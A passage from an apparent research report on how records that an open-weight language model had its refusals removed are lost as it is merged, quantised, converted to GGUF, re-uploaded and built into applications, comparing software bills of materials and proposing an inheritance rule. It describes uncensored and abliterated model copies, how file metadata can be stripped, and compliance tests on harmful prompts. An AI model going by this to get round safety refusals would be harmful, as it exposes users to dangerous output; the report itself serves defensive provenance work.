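Jewitt and colleagues mainly studied licences, which are a useful comparison because publishers have a legal reason to pass licence information on. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 let people reuse a model for almost any purpose if they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. On Hugging Face, a publisher can name the licence in the metadata without including either.

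One study examined 4,077 Hugging Face models labelled with permissive licences, each part of a traceable chain from a dataset to an application on GitHub. Only 4.2% of the models included the full licence text, and 3.2% included both the text and a copyright notice. Among the applications, 74.2% had both. Large organisations did no better than other publishers. Of 462 models and datasets from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the study, seven had both.

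Applications rarely included a model's copyright notice, even when the model's own notices were complete. The team examined 2,104 cases in which an application used such a model and found the copyright notice in 121 of them (5.75%). The search required matching wording, so it would have missed rephrased notices, but rephrasing is unlikely to explain most of the other 1,983 cases.

No such legal condition would require publishers to keep a note that a model's refusals had been removed. The note might still be passed on more often than a copyright notice, because some users would care about it more, though the licence results are not encouraging. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that platform design explains much of the difference between models and applications. GitHub is organised around files, and a licence file is a standard part of a project, while Hugging Face leads publishers to choose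 a label for the card. If they are right, what publishers record depends a good deal on what the site prompts them to enter.

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that they differed in about 15% of pairs. When they differed, the child's licence was usually more permissive. For example, Google's Gemma licence restricts certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass the terms on, but derivatives often appear under MIT or Apache-2.0, which have no such restrictions. A company that checked only the derivative's listed licence would not learn what the original developer had prohibited.

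On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have a card containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these phrases only in fine-tuned models and adapters, and infer that the software used to make these derivatives also writes their cards. They describe the overall trend as a thinning of documentation.

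A child model's card can be shorter than its parent's without being worse, because a link to the parent's card is enough for the architecture and original training data. But the parent's refusal results may no longer apply to the child. Automatically generated cards make missing refusal results harder to notice. The software can correctly fill in `base_model`, so the card looks complete even if nobody has tested the new model's refusals.

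Laufer and colleagues also found that nearly every model in a family tree has a card. But publishers declare family ties in the card's metadata, so a derivative without a card would usually not appear in a tree.

### Why few people trace a model's ancestry

The builder of G, the homework helper, would need to trace its model back through several generations to find the change at B. For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in applications on GitHub. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users said they traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent.

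The respondents could choose several obstacles from a list:

| Obstacle to tracing lineage | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across sites and papers | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Creators did not document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping adaptations | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| Derivatives not clearly linked to their parents | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format for lineage | 34.0% | 27.4% |
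| Inconsistent model names | 26.0% | 23.2% |

Hugging Face's fields address some of these complaints, at least for models on its site. Among respondents, 60.0% of producers and 40.0% of consumers check a base model through the platform's metadata, such as tags and cards. Far fewer (24.0% and 14.7%) audit the model or inspect its weights, so most people who check a model's origin rely on what its publisher declared.

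Only 22% of publishers reported complete documentation for more than four fifths of their models. Nearly two thirds said that time pressure often or always prevented it, and about two fifths blamed the technical difficulty of capturing every detail. Far fewer cited competitive concerns. Publishers who are short of time might still fill in a field that takes a few seconds, but testing a model on several hundred unsafe requests takes more work.

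Ajibode and colleagues also argue that much of the information exists but is in the wrong place. For instance, 67.5% of producers put training settings in the README file, while 42.0% of consumers look for them in configuration files, which seems to be a real mismatch. Their example of test results is weaker. They report that 65.0% of producers put test results in the README, while 37.7% of consumers expect them in the model card, but these are the same file on Hugging Face, so some respondents may have given the same answer in different words.

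Only about 7% of the producers and 5% of the consumers invited to the survey responded. Some invitations went specifically to recently active contributors, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about documentation. The published results list 11 reuse risks, but loss of refusals is not among them. The closest are hidden biases and security vulnerabilities. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many people would look for a loss of refusals if they knew it was possible.

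As remedies, consumers favoured a compulsory model-card template and a duty to disclose the models on which a new one depends. One consumer pointed out that Hugging Face already has a card format and called enforcing it "a small step". Producers preferred standard names, strict version numbers and a visual graph of a model's ancestry. They expected resistance to anything that added a separate task. Among producers, 60.0% expected resistance to compulsory use of the AI part of SPDX, a standard format for SBOMs, compared with 34.7% of consumers.

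Some producers said that when they suspect a flaw in a model they have built on, they trace dependencies to see which of their models it affects, but both groups reported relying more on testing behaviour. One producer said they would "run targeted evaluations on my model", which would work without a lineage record if the producer already knew what to test for.

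## How the record is lost when models are merged, repackaged and moved

Even if B's publisher honestly tags the model `abliterated`, the company building the homework helper may never see that tag, because it downloads F, and three other people have handled the model since B. Each of them chose what to copy from the previous record, or left the choice to a program.

### Copies and originals

Copies like F outnumber originals like B. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report from an AI security company, counts both on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The team searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected every repository from 15 accounts known for removing safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5 then rejected 30% of the 17,727 candidates as false positives and labelled the rest as 3,471 original edited models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547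 merges and 178 datasets.

A compressed copy repackages an edited model in a smaller format, and whoever makes it does not remove any refusals themselves. There were on average 2.4 such copies for each original, but the number varied widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals had about two each.

The people who copy edited models are mostly not the people who edited them. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that published edited models and at least 1,011 that published copies of them, and only 24% of the first group also published copies. Someone who makes a copy therefore usually learns about the edit only from the original's page, if at all. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One takes requests from the public and uses a partly automated process. Another has published more than 26,000 models, of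 which only 364 are copies of edited ones, so its owner is unlikely to have studied every model card.

This concentration could help, because a large share of all copies could keep their labels if a few accounts' software passed them on automatically. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but the other two made 40% of the copies counted.

The records were often incomplete from the start. For 21% of the originals, the metadata did not indicate the technique used to remove refusals. For 6.3% of all entries (777 of 12,360), 10a Labs could not identify the model at the top of the chain. Most of these were copies of models with invented names and no parent in their metadata. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports similar gaps. Of 1,620 models trained or fine-tuned on uncensored data, 637 listed a dataset, and of 548 abliterated models, 180 linked to the script used.

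The true losses are probably larger. 10a Labs found most of its models by searching for words that suggest a model has been edited, so its count would usually miss a copy that had lost those words and its parent's name. Its search for applications has the same limitation. By searching for the names of edited models and related terms, the team found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an edited model, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious. But the builder of G doesn't know that F descends from an edited model, and so would have no reason to mention those names or terms.

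The classifier is the study's main weakness. GPT-5 classified each repository once, nobody compared its decisions with human labels, and 10a Labs did not measure precision (the share of its finds that were correct) or recall (the share of real cases it found). The totals count repositories, so the same weights can appear several times. They also leave out private repositories and most other registries. The proportions seem more reliable. Compressed copies make up 66% of 10a Labs' entries and about 75% of those in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which used a different classification method but also began with keyword searches.

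10a Labs argues that removing an original does little to reduce supply, because the copies remain. Its example is the account that disappeared. It says the account's 936 copies persist elsewhere, but doesn't count how many survive. The general point is hard to dispute, but deleting an original also removes records. If Hugging Face deletes B, it also deletes the page that explained what was done to A. C, E and F stay online, but C's link to its parent is broken. Hugging Face could preserve the information without the weights by putting a short notice in place of the deleted page.

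### What a model file can carry

Some information can travel inside the model file itself, where it doesn't depend on anybody's web page. E's publisher would probably use the GGUF format. ggml, the software project that maintains it, designed it so that a single file holds everything a program needs to load the model. The file starts with a list of named entries, followed by the weights. In the specification that accompanies version 0.9.7 of ggml, these are the entries most relevant to lineage:

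| Entry | Content | Could it reveal B's change? |
|---|---|---|
| `general.base_model.*` | Name, author, version and address of each parent | Only if a parent's name happens to mention it |
| `general.source.*` | Address of the model that someone converted | Only if the reader follows the link |
| `general.finetune` | What the publisher optimised the model for | Yes, in a word or two |
| `general.tags` | Search terms | Yes, informally |
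| `general.description` | Free text | Yes |

All of these are optional. The specification requires little more than the model's architecture and, for quantised models, the version of the quantisation format. Programs should treat the value of a missing entry as unknown. GGUF has room for each parent's version and a unique identifier, while the Hub's `base_model` names only a repository. But GGUF has no standard entry for the relation between parent and child, or for a change in behaviour.

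Anyone can add entries, however, provided they prefix them with their community's name to avoid clashes. A group of publishers could start writing `examplegroup.refusals_changed` into their files without asking permission. ggml may promote an entry to the standard list if enough people use it. The specification still lists the metadata for tying an adapter to its exact parent as unfinished work.

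Few people fill in these entries by hand. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, includes a script that converts models to GGUF and collects the metadata. In a version from May 2025, the script copies the parents, tags, licence, languages and datasets from the metadata block at the top of the model card. It ignores `base_model_relation` and the prose below the block, including any warning about lost refusals.

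If there is no card, the script guesses what it can from a configuration file and the folder name. For a folder called `model-a-8b-abliterated`, it would recognise `8b` as the model's size and record `abliterated` as the purpose of the fine-tuning. Without the `8b`, it could not identify where the base name ends, and `abliterated` would appear only as part of the model's full name. The user can also supply a corrections file that overrides anything the script found.

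In the invented chain, the script has a slightly surprising effect. When the third person converts C to make E, the script reads C's card, so it writes C's parents into E's file. If B's repository is called `model-a-abliterated`, the result would include these lines:

```
general.name               = "Model C"
general.base_model.count   = 2
general.base_model.0.name  = "Model A Abliterated"
general.base_model.1.name  = "Model D"
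general.tags               = ["merge", "text-generation"]
```

E's page on Hugging Face would name only C as the parent, so it would lack a clue that the file contains. The tags come from C's card, so they include B's `abliterated` tag only if C's publisher repeated it. If B's publisher had chosen a name like `helpful-8b`, nothing in the file would suggest a change.

File metadata is also easy to edit. Debian, a distributor of free software, publishes the manual for a tool that copies a GGUF file with new metadata and can delete any entry by name. People need such tools for ordinary repairs, such as correcting the template that formats a conversation, but a missing tag is therefore no evidence that a model is unchanged. Each edit also changes the fingerprint of the whole file, even though the weights are the same, so comparing file fingerprints would no longer match E with its copy.

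### Uploading to another registry

People often copy models from Hugging Face to other platforms. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* looked for the uncensored models it had identified on five other platforms and found 3,826 of them (33%), mostly on OpenCSG and ModelScope. The cards on these copies gave Hugging Face as the source. But the researchers searched by author and model name, so they found the copies whose records had survived best and would have missed any that had been renamed.

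Ollama, a program for running models locally, has its own online registry, which was not among the five. In 10a Labs' sample of GitHub projects, 43% mention Ollama in their introductory text and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face, so many application builders may never open a Hugging Face model card.

Ollama's *Importing a Model* explains how to publish a model on Ollama. The user downloads a GGUF file, writes a text file called a Modelfile with one line giving the GGUF file's location, and runs a command to build the model under any name. They then copy it to a name that begins with their username and upload it. Someone who turned E into F this way would not have to state where the GGUF file came from.

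Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* lists eight instructions that a Modelfile can contain. They set the source model, running parameters, conversation template, system message, licence, example messages, minimum software version and extra capabilities. None is meant for recording a change in behaviour, although one can hold the full text of a licence. The source can be the name of another Ollama model, which would preserve a link to the parent. It can also be a file on the user's disk, in which case the record may be only a local path. The official example of displaying an existing model's Modelfile shows a path ending in a long fingerprint, which is useful for checking whether two files match but does not identify who made the model.

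Ollama can also return a structured summary of a model. In the example in its *Show model details*, the summary for a version of Google's Gemma 4 has an empty field called `parent_model`. This may be because Ollama treats the model as an original, although the summary gives its precision as Q4_K_M, which means somebody quantised it from a fuller version. The summary also reproduces dozens of entries from the GGUF file, such as the number of layers and the vocabulary, but none that list parents or tags. This one example doesn't show whether Ollama leaves such entries out or the file never had any, but a builder who relied on a summary like it would learn nothing about the model's ancestry.

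A Modelfile can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The system message guides the model's behaviour in every conversation, and an uploader could write one that encourages it to answer everything or makes it more cautious. Two Ollama models with the same weight fingerprint may therefore handle harmful requests differently.

The last step is when a model moves from the registry into an application, and the builder may have reasons to drop the model's name on purpose. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes a role-play service that offered users two edited models under its own labels, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to conceal the models' origins.

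### Where B's label disappears

The chain from B to G has four handovers, and B's label can go missing at any of them.

| Handover | What the next person does | What remains of B's label |
|---|---|---|
| B to C | Merges B with D and writes a new card naming both | The tag stays on B's page unless C's publisher types it again |
| C to E | Converts and quantises C with a script | B's name, inside the file |
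| E to F | Uploads the file to another registry under a new name | B's name may still be in the file, but the registry page need not show it |
| F to G | Builds an application and lists F as a component | Nothing, unless the builder inspects the file |

The tag disappears at the first handover. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or careless, because C's publisher may leave the tag out if they doubt that it still applies to the merged model.

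Even fairly conscientious people would lose the label often. If each of the four handovers preserves it 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it reaches G is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. For the label to reach G 90% of the time, each handover would have to preserve it more than 97% of the time. The 80% is only an assumption, and the last step could be far worse. In the licence study by Jewitt and colleagues, applications kept the model's copyright notice in under 6% of cases. If the last handover preserved the label at that rate, it would reach G about 3% of the time.

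In practice, the outcomes of different handovers are not independent, because software makes many of the choices. The conversion script always copies a tag from the metadata block and never copies a warning written in prose. An organisation that wanted labels to survive could probably achieve more by changing a handful of scripts and upload forms than by appealing to thousands of publishers.

### An inheritance rule

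Instead of relying on people to copy a label, a program could work it out from the links between models. Each model would have one of three values: "changed", "not changed" or "unknown". The value would state whether somebody has altered the model's handling of harmful requests since the original developer released it. The program would apply three rules:

- A repackaged copy takes its parent's value.
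- If an ancestor is missing from the record, the value is "unknown".
- A merge with a changed parent counts as "changed" until someone tests it.

B's publisher would have to declare the change once. The rest follows from the links.

| Model | Links available | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C | B (changed) and D (not changed) | Changed, until someone tests C |
| E | C | Changed |
| F, if the uploader names E | E | Changed |
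| F, if the uploader names no source | None | Unknown |

Either value for F would give the builder of G a reason to test the model before schools use it.

There is some evidence that a copy's refusal behaviour usually matches its parent's. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested 12 compressed models and their parents on 55 harmful prompts. The copies answered 68% of the prompts and the parents 72%. Twelve merges answered 66%, against 62% for the models that went into them. In one case, the parents answered 47% and 85% of the prompts and the merge answered 58%. The researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, so some of these replies may have been useless. They also drew the sample from models they had already classified as uncensored, so a merge that had regained its refusals was less likely to be included.

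The same study includes a rough test of passing labels along links. A keyword search of the metadata classified 74% of a labelled set of models correctly. A simple method that spreads known labels to related models and datasets got 87% right, and the researchers' own program, which also uses the text of the cards, got 99%. Models with poor descriptions would be harder to classify, since the labels came largely from publishers' descriptions. Some errors involved items with neither a description nor any links, which the inheritance rule would label "unknown". Others involved edited items with more links to ordinary items than to edited ones. The rule avoids that mistake because it marks an item as changed if even one parent was changed.

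The rule makes the opposite mistake of warning about some models that are fine. For example, Choudhary and colleagues' first four merges refused nearly as often as their more cautious parent. If C turned out like that, the rule would still mark it as "changed", and E and F would inherit the warning. Testing C once would correct its value, and the program could then update the copies. But somebody has to pay for the test, and C's publisher may have little to gain from it.

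The rule would also mark a model and all its copies as "changed" if someone trained the model to refuse more. A publisher who had improved a model's safeguards would reasonably object to it having the same mark as B, so the value should at least indicate whether compliance rose or fell.

Kadadekar found that quantising an ordinary model can sharply reduce its refusals, yet a program that treated the quantised version as a repackaged copy would label it "not changed". It would be safer to let a quantised version inherit "changed" from its parent, but to label it "unknown" when the parent is "not changed". The same rule should apply to a copy with a new system message and to any untested fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

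With those additions, many models would be marked "unknown". About 70% of the models that Jewitt and colleagues counted list no parent, whether or not they have one. If most models on the site had that value, users would soon ignore it. Publishers would need a way to state that a model has no parent, so that an empty field could mean only "unknown". Software inventories already allow "unknown" as a separate value.

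## What software bills of materials already do about modified components

Software developers also reuse, alter and republish each other's work, and they have spent years developing ways to record this. The main one is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. An SBOM can identify the original version of an altered component, exactly what was changed, and the flaw that the change fixed. How useful such a record would be for AI models depends on how closely a changed model resembles a changed program.

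### Finding a flawed component

In December 2021, security researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to log events. An attacker could run code on a server by getting a vulnerable program there to log a specially written line of text, such as one typed into a login form. According to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026), the vulnerable component was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. A company might have used Log4j without knowing it, because it had bought a product containing a reporting tool that contained Log4j.

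A company with a complete SBOM for each product could search for Log4j, check its version against the vulnerable ones, and know the same day which products to repair. Without SBOMs, a company had to ask every supplier or scan every machine. A complete SBOM can also show that a product is unaffected because it doesn't contain the component. An SBOM that covered only the top layer would have listed the reporting tool but not Log4j.

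### The US minimum elements

The US government began working on SBOMs before Log4Shell. NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, convened experts from several industries in 2018, and in May 2021 the president ordered the department to define the minimum contents of an SBOM. NTIA's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) lists seven data fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationship, author of the SBOM, and the time it was written. Most of these fields help a program match a component to entries in other databases, such as lists of known flaws.

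CISA replaced that list on 29 July 2026. The new fields include the component's licence, a hash (a fingerprint computed from the file) and the SBOM author's digital signature. The draft CISA had published for comment a year earlier, *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2025), went further than the final text on modified components.

| Version | Relationship that an SBOM must record | Treatment of modified components |
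|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | One component is included in another | "Derivation" is a recommended extra |
| August 2025 draft | One component is included in another, or "largely derived from" it | Authors must record the origin of all forked and backported software |
| July 2026 | One component is necessary for another to operate | No required record of derivation |

A fork is a copy of a program that someone develops separately from the original. Backporting means copying a fix from a newer version of a program into an older one. CISA says the final definition covers the minimum an organisation needs to assess and monitor a component's risks. A footnote partly makes up for what that definition leaves out. It lets the author of an SBOM list code that a developer copied from another project as an included component, named as if it were a local fork.

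Under the final wording, an adapter's parent belongs in the SBOM as a dependency, because the adapter cannot run without it. Oddly, the publisher of a fully fine-tuned, merged or quantised model can leave out the parent and still meet the minimum, because the model runs by itself. In the invented chain, the SBOM for G, the homework helper, would list F but could omit the models F came from. "Largely derived from" would have covered every link from F back to A, if F's uploader and the others had recorded them.

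CISA also allows authors to exclude files that are not code, and weights are arguably data. But CISA counts AI systems among the possible components of a product, so leaving F out altogether would be hard to justify. It adds no AI-specific fields and refers readers to the G7's separate list.

### Who has to supply an SBOM

Neither the 2021 list nor the 2026 one requires anyone to supply an SBOM. For a few years, US procurement policy came closer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes two White House memos, from 2022 and 2023, that told federal agencies to have their software suppliers attest that they had followed government guidance on secure development. Agencies were to obtain SBOMs only "as needed", according to Crowell & Moring's *Going Hard on Software*.

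The White House budget director rescinded both memos on 23 January 2026. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) calls the earlier requirements "unproven and burdensome" and lets each agency decide whether its contracts should require an SBOM on request. Some contracts call for more. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) advises companies interested in Golden Dome, the US missile-defence programme, to prepare bills of materials that cover components throughout the supply chain.

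Since 2023, at least one US statute, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to include an SBOM when they apply to the FDA to market a new device.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, imposes a much broader duty that is not yet in force. Manufacturers will have to document components in a common machine-readable format, covering at least the top-level dependencies, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the software firm noze. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timetable gives 11 December 2027 as the date of full application. A duty to report severe incidents and actively exploited flaws has applied since 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms.

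Products that reach the market before the 2027 date will generally be exempt from the SBOM duty unless their makers substantially modify them afterwards, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The SBOM is part of a product's technical documentation, so customers may not see it. If the company behind G sold it as a software product in the EU in 2028, it would presumably have to list F, but the SBOM need only cover top-level dependencies, so it could omit E, C and B. An SBOM limited to top-level dependencies would also have omitted Log4j, which was inside the reporting tool.

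### How complete SBOMs are in practice

CISA describes growing adoption and much better tools but does not measure how many producers supply SBOMs or how many components they leave out. NTIA had asked recipients to tolerate occasional mistakes because the practice was new. CISA dropped that request because, it says, recipients can now expect accurate data. But it also suggests checking for missing components with tools that analyse the finished program, so it evidently doesn't expect every list to be complete.

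A complete SBOM can take a lot of work to produce. Alrich, who writes a blog about software security, estimated that to complete the SBOM for one typical product, a supplier would have to obtain 22,500 other SBOMs and identify 1.7 million relationships from them. At an hour per SBOM, this would take one person more than ten years. The estimate relies on a rough assumption that each component has 150 components of its own, and automation has improved since, so it mainly illustrates the scale of the problem.

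A model's ancestry is tiny by comparison. G depends on F, which has five ancestors. Recording them takes very little work if each publisher names the previous model, although reconstructing a missing link can be difficult. Effort is therefore a weaker objection to recording models' ancestry than to producing complete software SBOMs. It may still matter to publishers, since most of those in Ajibode and colleagues' survey expected resistance to compulsory use of the AI part of SPDX, one of the two main SBOM formats.

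### A patched library

The other main format, CycloneDX, has had a record for modified components, called a pedigree, since March 2019. Ecma International's *Terms and definitions* defines a pedigree as data on the lineage of software or how someone created or altered it. HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, the documentation for a tool that writes these records, says pedigrees are for components that people modify, redistribute and combine with others. This is also a fair description of what happened to model A.

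A small invented example shows how the record works. A printer manufacturer uses version 2.1 of a library called textparse. The library sets aside 512 bytes of memory for a document's title, accepts titles of up to 512 bytes, and then adds a one-byte end marker. A title of exactly 512 bytes therefore pushes the marker into neighbouring memory, which an attacker might exploit. The library's authors fix the flaw in version 3.0, but that version doesn't work with the printer's other software. The manufacturer copies the fix into version 2.1 instead:

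```diff
- if (length <= 512)
+ if (length < 512)
```

A programmer can see from these two lines what changed and why, then confirm the repair by printing a document with a 512-byte title.

If the printer's SBOM listed only "textparse 2.1", it would cause a false alarm. Customers would look up the component in a vulnerability database and find that version 2.1 has a known flaw. Alrich (2023) warns that suppliers who backport many fixes will face this problem once they start publishing SBOMs. With a pedigree, the manufacturer can record the repair:

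```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "textparse",
  "version": "2.1-printer1",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "library", "name": "textparse", "version": "2.1" }
    ],
    "patches": [
      {
        "type": "backport",
        "diff": {
          "text": {
            "content": "- if (length <= 512)\n+ if (length < 512)"
          }
        },
        "resolves": [
          { "type": "security", "id": "CVE-EXAMPLE" }
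        ]
      }
    ],
    "notes": "Title check copied from version 3.0"
  }
}
```

The `ancestors` entry identifies the original and its exact version, which Hugging Face's `base_model` field cannot do. The `diff` shows the change. The `resolves` entry links the change to a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws, so a program can cancel the false alarm without human review. The example in CycloneDX's *Pedigree* also lists the commits, the individual changes that programmers saved, with the author, date and a short message for each.

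Another field, `variants`, is for components that are clearly related but in an unknown way. MetaCPAN, a documentation site for Perl software, gives the example of two components with nearly identical code, where one may derive from the other or both from a common ancestor. In Stella Ops' *pedigree support*, a sample record for Debian's copy of the OpenSSL encryption library lists the original OpenSSL release as the ancestor and Red Hat's separately maintained copy as a variant. The field would suit a model whose weights closely resemble another's but whose publisher names no parent.

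### Statements about flaws and missing information

A product can contain a flawed component and still be safe, because the manufacturer may have disabled the faulty part or the product may never run it. NTIA cites suppliers' data suggesting that only a relatively small percentage of vulnerable components cause a security problem in actual use. Suppliers can therefore publish a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which names a product and a known flaw and gives a status such as "affected" or "not affected". The printer manufacturer would use the status "fixed".

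NTIA recommends keeping information about flaws separate from the SBOM and linking the two. An SBOM describes one build of a program and rarely needs to change, while researchers may find a new flaw in that build at any time. The same reasoning applies to models, because F's weights and ancestry are fixed, but somebody may later test F in another language and get a much higher compliance rate.

SBOM authors must also mark missing information. Under NTIA's rules, readers should assume that a component's list of dependencies is incomplete unless the author says it is complete. CISA has extended this duty to every required field and asks authors to distinguish information they do not have from information they are withholding. If the author withholds essential data, the recipient may treat the SBOM as incomplete. If a component has no identifiable producer, the author should write that its provenance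 is unknown.

CISA asks for the name of whoever created a component. The uploader of F only copied it, so G's builder would have to find the creator or say that the creator is unknown. But derivation is no longer part of a required field, so the builder can leave out F's parents without marking them "unknown". A reader then can't tell whether F has no parents or nobody looked for them.

### Licence notices

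Software licences required notices of modification long before SBOMs existed. Section 4(b) of the Apache 2.0 licence requires anyone who distributes modified files to add "prominent notices stating that You changed the files". Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL) has a similar rule and also requires a date. According to its preamble, the rule protects earlier authors from blame for problems that later authors introduce. The developer of a base model would have the same interest once people started using a derivative of it.

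The licences of well-known open-weight models differ on this point:

| Licence | Example of a model | What the publisher of a changed version must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss-120b | That they changed the files |
| Gemma terms of use | Gemma 3 | That they modified the files |
| Llama 3.3 licence | Llama 3.3 70B | The model's origin, by starting the new name with "Llama" |
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | Nothing about changes |

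None of these licences requires a description of the change. If A had an Apache licence, B's publisher could comply by writing "I changed these files", and so could someone who had fine-tuned A to draft contracts. The notice is still somewhat useful, because readers can tell from it that A's published test results may no longer apply. But quantising a model also changes its files, so if everyone complied, nearly every derivative would have the same notice and readers would learn little from it.

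Compliance with the licence clause on changed files is probably poor. Jewitt and colleagues did not count notices of modification, but few of the permissively licensed models they studied included even the licence text. Publishers who leave out the licence are unlikely to be careful about marking changed files.

### Where the comparison with software fails

Part of the software approach works for models without adjustment. Suppose G's builder keeps a pedigree that goes back to A, and two years later someone reports that B's publisher removed the model's refusals. The builder can search for B and find G at once, as a company with good SBOMs could find Log4j. This requires only names, versions and links, which CycloneDX already has fields for.

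The `patches` field is much less useful. B's publisher could subtract A's weights from B's and publish the difference, but the result might be billions of small numbers. A programmer can read the two lines from textparse, but nobody could tell from reading these numbers that the model will now explain how to rob a bank. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2026) argue that standards for traditional software cannot meaningfully capture trained models and fine-tuned versions, which is why they helped extend SPDX.

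The purpose of a weight change is also harder to state reliably. CycloneDX lets a patch's author classify the issue it resolves as a security flaw, a defect or an enhancement. Almost everyone would call the title bug in textparse a flaw. B's publisher might sincerely record the loss of refusals as an enhancement, and a company testing content filters would agree. Someone who weakened a model's refusals by accident, as Cao and colleagues did with ordinary instruction data, would honestly record the purpose as better instruction-following, and a reader would have no reason to suspect a problem.

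Even a publisher who wanted to report the loss as a defect would have no number to put in `resolves`. Security researchers, suppliers and scanning tools all use CVE numbers, so one report about Log4j can be matched automatically to thousands of SBOMs. There is no equivalent shared catalogue for behavioural defects in models.

Creating such a catalogue would require agreement on what counts as an entry. A copy of textparse either has the faulty line or doesn't, but a model's compliance rate depends on the requests used and, as Sokhansanj found when comparing two graders, on who judges the answers. The catalogue would therefore need a standard test and a threshold, and people who disagree about which requests a model should refuse would probably disagree about both.

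Published defects could also make the better-tested model look worse. NTIA points out that a program with many disclosed flaws may be less risky than one with few, because researchers are examining it and its supplier is dealing with what they find. If B had a published compliance rate of 90% and F had no published rate, a careless buyer might prefer F.

Finally, a software flaw stays in every copy of a component until someone repairs it, so finding the component in a product's list is strong evidence that the product has the flaw. A loss of refusals may not persist through merging and quantising, so finding B among F's ancestors is only a reason to test F.

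## Where an AI bill of materials could hold a behavioural change

An AIBOM should suit model B better than a format designed for patched libraries. The most important schemes are the G7 list of minimum elements, which sets out what an AIBOM should contain, and SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for writing one. B's publisher could disclose the loss of refusals under any of the three, but none has a dedicated place for it. Publishers would each describe it in their own words, and a program searching thousands of AIBOMs could easily miss these disclosures.

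### The G7 minimum elements

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries and the European Commission published the list in May 2026. Experts in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wrote it between August 2025 and February 2026. It has 50 elements in seven clusters, which cover the AIBOM itself, the whole AI system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

The group says its voluntary list creates no requirements, standards or legislation, although laws in some countries may already cover some of the elements. ANSSI expects the list to change as AI develops.

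Four elements come closest to describing what happened to B:

| Element | What it should contain | What B's publisher could write |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | Capabilities, known limitations and lineage | "Made from A; does not refuse harmful requests" |
| Model training properties | Training techniques, including fine-tuning | "Weights edited to remove refusals" |
| Security controls | Protective measures in place | Nothing, if B has none |
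| Security metrics | Results of security tests | A compliance rate on jailbreak prompts |

The model description element is the best fit, and a conscientious publisher could fully explain B's history there in two sentences. But that element must also cover intended uses, software dependencies and the model's other limitations. The group does not specify which limitations an author should mention.

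For training properties, the group suggests linking to documentation such as a model card. If B's card doesn't mention refusals, its publisher could fill in this element correctly without telling readers anything about them. The examples are all training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, so someone who removed refusals by editing weights directly might reasonably decide that the element did not apply.

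The examples of security controls include adversarial robustness training, defences against malicious prompts, and filters on inputs and outputs. An author lists the controls that exist, so a reader of B's AIBOM can't tell whether an empty entry means that B has no controls or that nobody filled it in. Copying an old entry could be worse, because if A's AIBOM lists robustness training and B's publisher uses it as a template, the line may stay in after the protection has gone.

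The group gives resilience against manipulation by third parties as its example of a security metric. A compliance rate on jailbreak prompts fits that description well, but a rate on plain harmful requests fits less well, because a user who asks for a phishing script isn't manipulating the model. B was changed to answer these plain requests. The group asks authors to write "unknown" if they lack a model's version or hash, but gives no such instruction for limitations, controls or metrics.

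The list is stronger on ancestry. An author should record when one component is "largely derived from" another. CISA, one of the seven agencies, left that wording out of its own final SBOM list two months later, but the G7 elements add to the ordinary SBOM elements, so a company that followed both lists would still record derivation. The builder of G, the homework helper, would list F and, if they could identify it, the model that F came from.

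The group considered including an element for how autonomously an AI system makes decisions, but left it out. Members thought this was relevant to cybersecurity, but noted that countries may handle it differently, including through safety requirements. The group could well apply the same reasoning to refusals.

### The SPDX AI profile

SPDX groups its rules by subject into profiles. In the AI profile of version 3.0.1, an entry called an `AIPackage` describes a model or an AI application (SPDX, 2024). Its 15 AI-specific fields are all optional. The required fields are general ones, such as the supplier, version, release time and download location. To conform to the profile, the AIBOM's author must also link the model to a declared licence and a concluded licence, according to SPDX's *AI*. An AIBOM for B could therefore conform without containing anything about safety.

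Four of the optional fields could hold something about B's change:

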